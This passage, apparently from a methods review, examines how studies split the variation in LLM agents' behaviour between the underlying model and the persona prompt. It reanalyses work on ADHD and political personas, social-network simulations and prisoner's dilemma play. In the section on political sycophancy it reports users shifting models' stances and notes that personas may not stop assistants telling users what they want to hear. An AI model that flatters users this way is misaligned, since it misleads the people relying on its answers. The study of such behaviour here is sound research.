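Shares of variance need confidence intervals as much as averages do, and these intervals are often wide. In the film example, with 20 ratings from different people, the partial η² of 0.26 has a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.48. Lakens uses 90% because a 90% interval excludes zero whenever the usual test is significant at the 5% level. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (2019) explains the calculation. Analysts first find the range of true effects, expressed as a number Λ, that could plausibly have produced the test statistic. They then convert both ends of the range into shares with the formula Λ / (Λ + N), where N is the number of observations.

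An interval can also be too narrow because it covers only one source of uncertainty. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* reports that prompts account for 36.4% of the variance in originality, with an interval from 35.8% to 37.1%. The interval comes from resampling the 100 answers within each combination of model and prompt, so it shows how much the share would change if the researchers collected new answers from the same 12 models and ten prompts. If the ten prompts are a random sample of possible prompts, a rough calculation that holds the other variance components constant gives an interval from 21% to 66%.

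Cross-validation checks a share by prediction. The analyst estimates the effects from part of the data, uses them to predict the rest, and calculates:

cross-validated share = 1 − (squared prediction errors / squared distances from the average)

Cross-validation removes the bias that inflates η². If ten personas had no effect and each was run three times, η² would average 31%, but the cross-validated share would usually be below zero because the persona averages would predict new runs worse than the overall average does.

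The meaning of the result depends on which data the analyst holds out. Holding out single runs tests whether the effects recur with the same models and prompts, while holding out a whole model tests whether they carry over to a new one. The second test is much harder, and it is the relevant one for a developer about to change models. The analyst should also hold out whole matches, never single rounds, because the rounds of a match are not independent.

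### Why "model or persona?" is often a poor question

The interaction in the first table accounts for only 9% of the variance, but ignoring it can lead to a large prediction error. Suppose the team had tested only three of the four cells and predicted the last one by adding the effects. Model A cooperates 20 points less with the selfish prompt than with the prosocial one, so the team would expect model B to fall from 60% to 40%, when it actually falls to 0%.

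The prompt's effect is three times as large on model B as on model A, so which factor matters more depends on the developer's starting model and prompt. If a developer uses model B with the prosocial prompt, switching to the selfish prompt changes cooperation by 60 points, while switching to model A changes it by 30. If the developer starts with model A and the prosocial prompt, changing the prompt makes a difference of 20 points and changing the model makes a difference of 30. The model accounts for more of the variance overall, but the prompt matters more for the first developer.

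In an extreme case, the model and the prompt can each have a share of zero. Suppose model A cooperates 90% of the time with one prompt and 10% with the other, and model B does the reverse. Both models average 50%, and so do both prompts. The interaction therefore accounts for all of the variance between cells, even though changing either the model or the prompt alters cooperation by 80 points. Neither factor can be said to matter more, because the effect of each depends on the other.

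Real data also contain interactions between model and prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the variance between models was 0.037 with the basic prompt and 0.112 with a prompt that called the model the most creative person on the planet. The persona made the models differ more, so the share of variance attributed to the model would depend on whether the experiment included that persona.

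Some analyses can't detect interactions, and others leave them out. *DEPART* notes that the highest-level interaction in its data can't be distinguished from chance, because there is only one observation per cell. *Measure what Matters* (2025) attributes about 3.7% of the variance in its agents' responses to persona, but its analysis had no term for personas that behave differently in different scenarios. Any such effect is counted as unexplained variance, so the paper describes 3.7% as a lower bound.

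A study should publish the average for every cell and the effects in percentage points, with intervals, alongside any shares of variance. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the model accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in observers' ratings, because the personas ranged from none to intense and produced most of the variance. Yet for characters of moderate intensity, average ratings ran from 10.0 for Claude to 18.6 for GPT-5.1. A team that needed a moderate character would notice this difference, which the 2.6% share does not reflect.

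## How much do published studies attribute to the model, and how much to the persona?

Published estimates of the model's or the persona's share range from under 1% to over 90%. *Stable Personas* attributes about nine tenths of the variance in its scores to the persona, as does *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026), which gave models political beliefs. The model mattered more than the persona in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, which studies a simulated social network. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) obtained two very different figures for the persona from a single experiment in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, which measured play in the prisoner's dilemma, gives no share for the persona but publishes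 the averages needed to calculate one.

| Study | Outcome | Personas compared | Models | Persona's share | Model's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Personas* | ADHD score the model gives itself | 4 | 7 | 92.3% | 0.3% | – |
| *Stable Personas* | ADHD score observers give its writing | 4 | 7 | 89.5% | 2.6% | – |
| Bućan and colleagues | Economic position, from 70 answers | 13 | 7 | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
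| Bućan and colleagues | Social position, from 70 answers | 13 | 7 | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| *Disentangling Models from Personas* | Comments per post, two models per network | up to 43 | 5 | 8.6% | 10.2% | – |
| *Disentangling Models from Personas* | Comments per post, three models per network | up to 43 | 5 | 7.0% | 15.6% | – |
| *Disentangling Models from Personas* | Comments per post, four models per network | up to 43 | 4 | 5.6% | 31.7% | – |
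| Fu and colleagues | Political stance of one answer | 3 | 5, analysed separately | 11–25% | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues | How far a user moves the stance | 2 | 5, analysed separately | 0.1–1.3% | – | – |
| *Payoff scaling* | Cooperation rate | 2 | 6 | 0.4% | 26% | 73% |

If an analysis included a no-persona condition, the number of personas counts it. A dash means the analysis did not estimate that share. The last row is calculated from the study's averages, as explained below.

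Most of the difference between the top and bottom of the table comes from which outcome is measured and how strongly the personas differ on it. Averaging explains much of the gap between the two political studies. The choice of models matters most in the social network and game studies, where leaving out one model changes the shares considerably.

### Scoring the trait that the prompt describes

*Stable Personas* based its personas on the diagnostic criteria for ADHD, with symptoms of low, moderate or high intensity, and included a condition without a persona. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, described a working day and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three models then rated the descriptions on an observer version of the questionnaire. Self-ratings averaged 1.2 points with the low persona, 18.5 with the moderate one and 29.0 with the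 high one. Because the low and high averages are about 28 points apart on a 36-point scale, nothing other than the persona, including the choice of model, can account for much of the variance in self-ratings.

The 92.3% therefore shows that the models understood their prompts, but it is weak evidence that personas generally outweigh models, because the figure depends on the chosen intensities. In a simple calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the persona accounts for 93% of the variance across all four conditions, close to the published share. With equal numbers of runs, that share would be 71% for the moderate and high personas alone, and 17% for the moderate persona and no persona.

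The analysis also has no term for interactions between conditions, such as persona and format. Each persona came in three formats, one of which described the character with ratings on a seven-point scale. Compared with ordinary text, the ratings lowered the moderate persona's average self-report from 21.1 to 15.1 but raised the high persona's from 28.2 to 30.1. These opposite effects partly cancel, and format accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. Any interaction is included in the 6.8% of variance left unexplained, which the paper treats as variation between repeated conversations. The paper may therefore overstate how much the models vary between conversations and understate their sensitivity to format.

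In a second experiment, with conversations of 18 turns, observers' ratings of the high persona fell by an average of 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18 (5.5 for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude). Yet the turn accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in observers' ratings, because the three persona intensities still differed far more from one another. The persona accounted for 80.3% and the model for 4.0%.

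The persona's share can almost vanish when the personas differ less sharply. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), agents with 24 different profiles rated how negative or positive urban scenes seemed, on a scale from −2 to 2. Empathetic agents gave an average of −0.08 and pragmatic ones −0.25. Personality accounted for 0.14% of the variance, although the difference was highly significant because there were 60,000 ratings. Being pragmatic has no obvious bearing on how a street looks, whereas a description of severe ADHD symptoms nearly determines the answers to an ADHD questionnaire.

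The same persona can have a large effect on one outcome and none on another. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gave agents personas low in agreeableness. In bargaining, the rate of agreement fell to 1% or less for all three models with results. In coding, the personas had no significant effect on progress for three of the four models. A variance analysis could therefore make the persona look decisive or irrelevant, depending on the task.

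### Seventy answers in one score

Bućan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and four other models with 12 political personas. The personas were economically left-wing or right-wing, or socially authoritarian or libertarian, each at three levels of intensity. Each persona was a prompt of 70 to 250 words that assigned beliefs to the model. The most extreme left-wing persona, for example, regarded all wealth as structural theft. Each model rated its agreement with 70 political statements on a five-point scale, ten times with every persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers in total.

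The shares of 88% to 93% apply to positions on several scales, such as economic left to right, and not to single answers. The researchers calculated these positions by combining each set of 70 answers. This removed the variation between statements, which would otherwise have counted as unexplained. Once the analysis includes the interaction between model and persona, only about 1% of the variance remains unexplained on each of the two main scales.

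The personas did have a very large effect. The team tested on DeepSeek V3.1 whether a long prompt alone could have caused it. A neutral persona as long as the most extreme ones moved the model's position by 3.9 points on scales from 0 to 100, while the four most extreme political personas moved it by an average of 37.8. But as with the ADHD questionnaire, the test's questions cover what the prompt has just described, and the model only has to choose a level of agreement.

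Bućan and colleagues accept that the personas' share is large partly because they chose personas to cover the political spectrum. They argue that this choice does not explain the model's small share, because a model that resisted the prompts would have raised that share. However, such a model would mostly have raised the interaction between model and persona instead. The personas push answers in opposite directions, so a model that ignored all of them could have nearly the same average position as one that followed all of them. The interaction is three to seven times as large as the model's own share.

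The models also differed in ways that their average positions don't show. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview gave a neutral answer 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6.4% of the time. A follow-up combined each economic position with a position on government authority to make four personas. It then measured the share of the map of possible positions enclosed by each model's four average answers. This share was 31% to 39% for Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi, and 13% to 15% for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. A developer who wants an agent to represent an unusual combination of views therefore has good reason to consider which model to use.

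The paper also cites an audit of 26 models in which the model accounted for more than 90% of the variance. That audit kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, so the persona could not account for any variance. The two results are compatible, because changing the persona shifts a model's political answers much more than rewording the questions does.

### Where an agent stands and how far a user can move it

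Fu and colleagues used three personas from the Pew Research Center's typology of the American public, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. Five models wrote comments of up to 200 words on news events based on 450 political dilemmas. In some conditions the prompt also included the user's political identity, the user's opinion, or both. Three other models scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

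The persona accounted for 24.9% of the variance in these scores for DeepSeek V3.1, about 21% for Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and between 11% and 13% for o4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2. These figures are much lower than those of Bućan and colleagues, largely because the team analysed single comments. The paper attributes the residual variance, 58% to 66% of the total, to differences between dilemmas. Averaging each condition over the 450 dilemmas would have removed nearly all of it. DeepSeek's 24.9% would then have risen to between 59% and 73%, so averaging alone could explain more than half of the gap between the two studies. The milder personas may explain some of the rest, as may the changes in the user's identity and opinion, which added variance.

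The team analysed each model separately, so they did not estimate the share attributable to the model, but the models differed considerably. In a test of 13 models without personas, the researchers compared the effects of right-leaning and left-leaning user identities. The difference ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5.

Another analysis measured how far the user's identity or opinion moved each comment from the model's usual position. Whether the model had a persona accounted for at most 1.3% of the variance in this distance. Both findings can be true of the same agent. Suppose a model scores 0 without a persona and −5 with a left-wing one, and a conservative user moves it 4 points to the right in either case. The persona then shifts the agent's position by 5 points but doesn't change how far the user moves it.

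Some personas could still help an agent resist its users despite the 1.3% figure, because the analysis compared having any of the three personas with having none and ignored the direction of the movement. If a left-wing persona gave way more to left-wing users and less to right-wing ones, the two changes could cancel out. Still, these results give developers little reason to expect that a centrist persona will stop an assistant from telling users what they want to hear.

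### Comments from other agents

*Disentangling Models from Personas* measured how many comments each agent received per post on a simulated social network, which is a less direct measure of the agent's own conduct. The agents both posted and commented. Their personas came from real accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and each prompt contained the account's name, self-description and up to five earlier posts. The researchers rotated the models so that the same persona ran on different models in different simulations. The models were Qwen3 32B, Magistral Small, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4 32B and Gemma 4 31B, but the four-model networks in the main analysis did not include Gemma.

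The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post on Magistral than on gpt-oss (8.9 compared with 11.5). As the number of models in a network rose from two to four, the model's share of the variance tripled and the persona's fell. Cross-validation gives a different result for the smallest networks, those with two models, where the shares were practically equal (6.7% for the model and 6.8% for the persona). The cross-validated shares were 14.9% and 2.5% with three models, and 31.6% and −7.0% with four. The negative share means that knowing the persona's average made predictions worse.

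The cross-validated figures use scores standardised within each simulation. Differences between whole simulations accounted for 35% of the variance in two-model networks but only 5% in four-model ones, which could have produced part of the rise in the model's share. The share still rises after standardisation, so these differences do not fully explain the increase.

A better explanation is the presence of gpt-oss, whose agents attracted far more comments than the others. It was included in about 40% of the two-model simulations, about 60% of the three-model ones and all of the four-model ones. Whether an agent ran on gpt-oss accounted for 0.8%, 9.3% and 28.8% of the variance, respectively. In the simulations without gpt-oss, the model's share was 11.7% with two models and 9.3% with three, so it did not rise. Agents running on gpt-oss received 48% more comments than chance would predict in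 three-model networks and 93% more in four-model ones. The results therefore show that one popular model became more dominant, but they don't establish that models in general matter more in a more varied network.

Leaving out other models also changes the shares. In two-model networks, the model's share was 2.3% and the persona's 13.3% when GLM-4 was left out, and 25.2% and 9.2% when Magistral was left out. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model hardly matters or that it matters far more than the persona, depending on which of the five models they included.

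The number of comments a model receives also depends on the agents that write them and on the rules of the network. The researchers stopped any model from writing much more than its share of the posts. In a three-model test without this rule, GLM-4 wrote far more than its share, and gpt-oss went from receiving 27% more comments than expected to 52% fewer, even though no persona or model had changed.

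The result also depends on whether comments are counted in total or per post. With total comments, the persona appeared to matter more than the model in two-model networks, because some personas posted more often than others. Counting comments per post removes this effect, which made sense for studying which posts attract replies. But it also removes some of the most relevant evidence on whether a persona changes what an agent does, since how often an agent posts is its own behaviour and the replies come from other agents. The total counts aren't a fair comparison either, because the rule about posting shares limited how much the models could differ in how often they posted.

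### Recognizing the model and the persona in a post

The same study trained classifiers on 145,090 posts and comments written by the agents. Given a single text, a classifier identified the correct model out of five 92% of the time, and the correct persona out of 43 33% of the time. Accuracy for models was still 90% on personas left out of the classifier's training data. When the researchers averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, the closest match to each combination was usually the same model with a different persona.

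The two percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing would be right 20% of the time for models and 2.3% for personas. A short comment may also reveal little of an agent's character. When the researchers combined all of an agent's posts, a classifier based on its words identified the model 80% of the time and the persona 73% of the time. Another classifier, based on the meaning of the posts, did slightly better on personas (83%) than on models (79%). A third, based only on style, identified the model 76% of the time and the persona 22%.

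The model seems to influence mainly how an agent writes, and the persona what it writes about. Some of the persona's influence may be copying, since the prompt contained earlier posts whose topics the agent could reuse. After the researchers controlled for the length and style of the posts, neither the model nor the persona added more than 1% to the explained variance in comments. These results don't show that the personas had little effect, because an agent can follow its persona closely and still write in a style that other agents ignore.

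### One-line personas with opposite effects

*Payoff scaling* provides the table's only decomposition of play in a game. Copies of the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player's prompt included the line "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The experimenters ran 2,000 games for each of six models, covering ten penalty sizes and five languages.

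The study reports that the model accounted for 45.4% of the variance in cooperation among its five main models. Interactions between the model and the penalty size or language accounted for another 35%. This analysis used averages over the two personas, so it could not attribute any variance to the persona. The published averages make it possible to include the persona. The table shows how often each model cooperated under each persona, averaged over penalties and languages.

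| Model | Cooperative persona | Selfish persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 60% | 61% |
| Grok 4.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 80% |

Across these 12 averages, the model accounts for 26% of the variance, the persona for 0.4% and the interaction between them for 73%. The persona's share is tiny because its effects cancel out across models. Changing the persona moves cooperation by an average of 32 percentage points, up in some models and down in others.

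The study reports Gemini 3.1 only in its appendix, because Google had labelled the model a preview and might change it. Without Gemini 3.1, the shares become 37% for the model, 14% for the persona and 49% for the interaction. The persona's larger share would not reassure a developer, because it arises from an effect opposite to the one intended. On average, the remaining five models cooperated 17 points less when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one.

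The researchers suggest that the interrogation story causes the reversals. A "cooperative" suspect could be one who stands by a partner or one who helps the police, and Qwen and Grok may have acted on the second meaning. If so, part of the 73% reflects an ambiguous word, and a prompt that described caring about the other player's outcome might work more consistently. The calculation also covers only two very short prompts and games between copies, so it can't measure how much the opponent matters.

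### The missing experiment

Few studies vary both the model and the values in the prompt and then measure what agents do. None of those covered here both varies the opponent and reports what share of the variance each factor explains. The studies in the table kept the basic task the same, although Wang and colleagues found that the story around a task can matter far more than the persona.

Several experiments have part of the design needed to separate the model's effect from the persona's. Ye and colleagues varied the models and the opponents, but changed only the layout of the persona. Leon and colleagues varied the models and the personas, but used a single opponent. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave 14 models 50 personas in games that reward players for making the same choice or different choices. Each persona described a human the model was playing for. The personas brought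 the models' choices closer to people's, but the models remained significantly worse than people at choosing differently from one another. Across all pairs of models, the personas made coordination harder. The study compares rates of agreement, so it doesn't show how much of the variation is associated with the persona and how much with the model.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) comes closest to testing value prompts. It ran the ultimatum game ten times for each of 270 combinations of model, prompted belief (such as a belief in fairness) and reasoning method. The effects of the beliefs and the differences between models in how much they offered remained significant after the analysis allowed for similarities between repeated runs. But six of the eight differences in how models responded to offers were no longer significant, so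 the model's share could be larger for the player who makes an offer than for the one who receives it. The paper reports regression coefficients but not shares of variance, which could be calculated from its 2,700 simulations.
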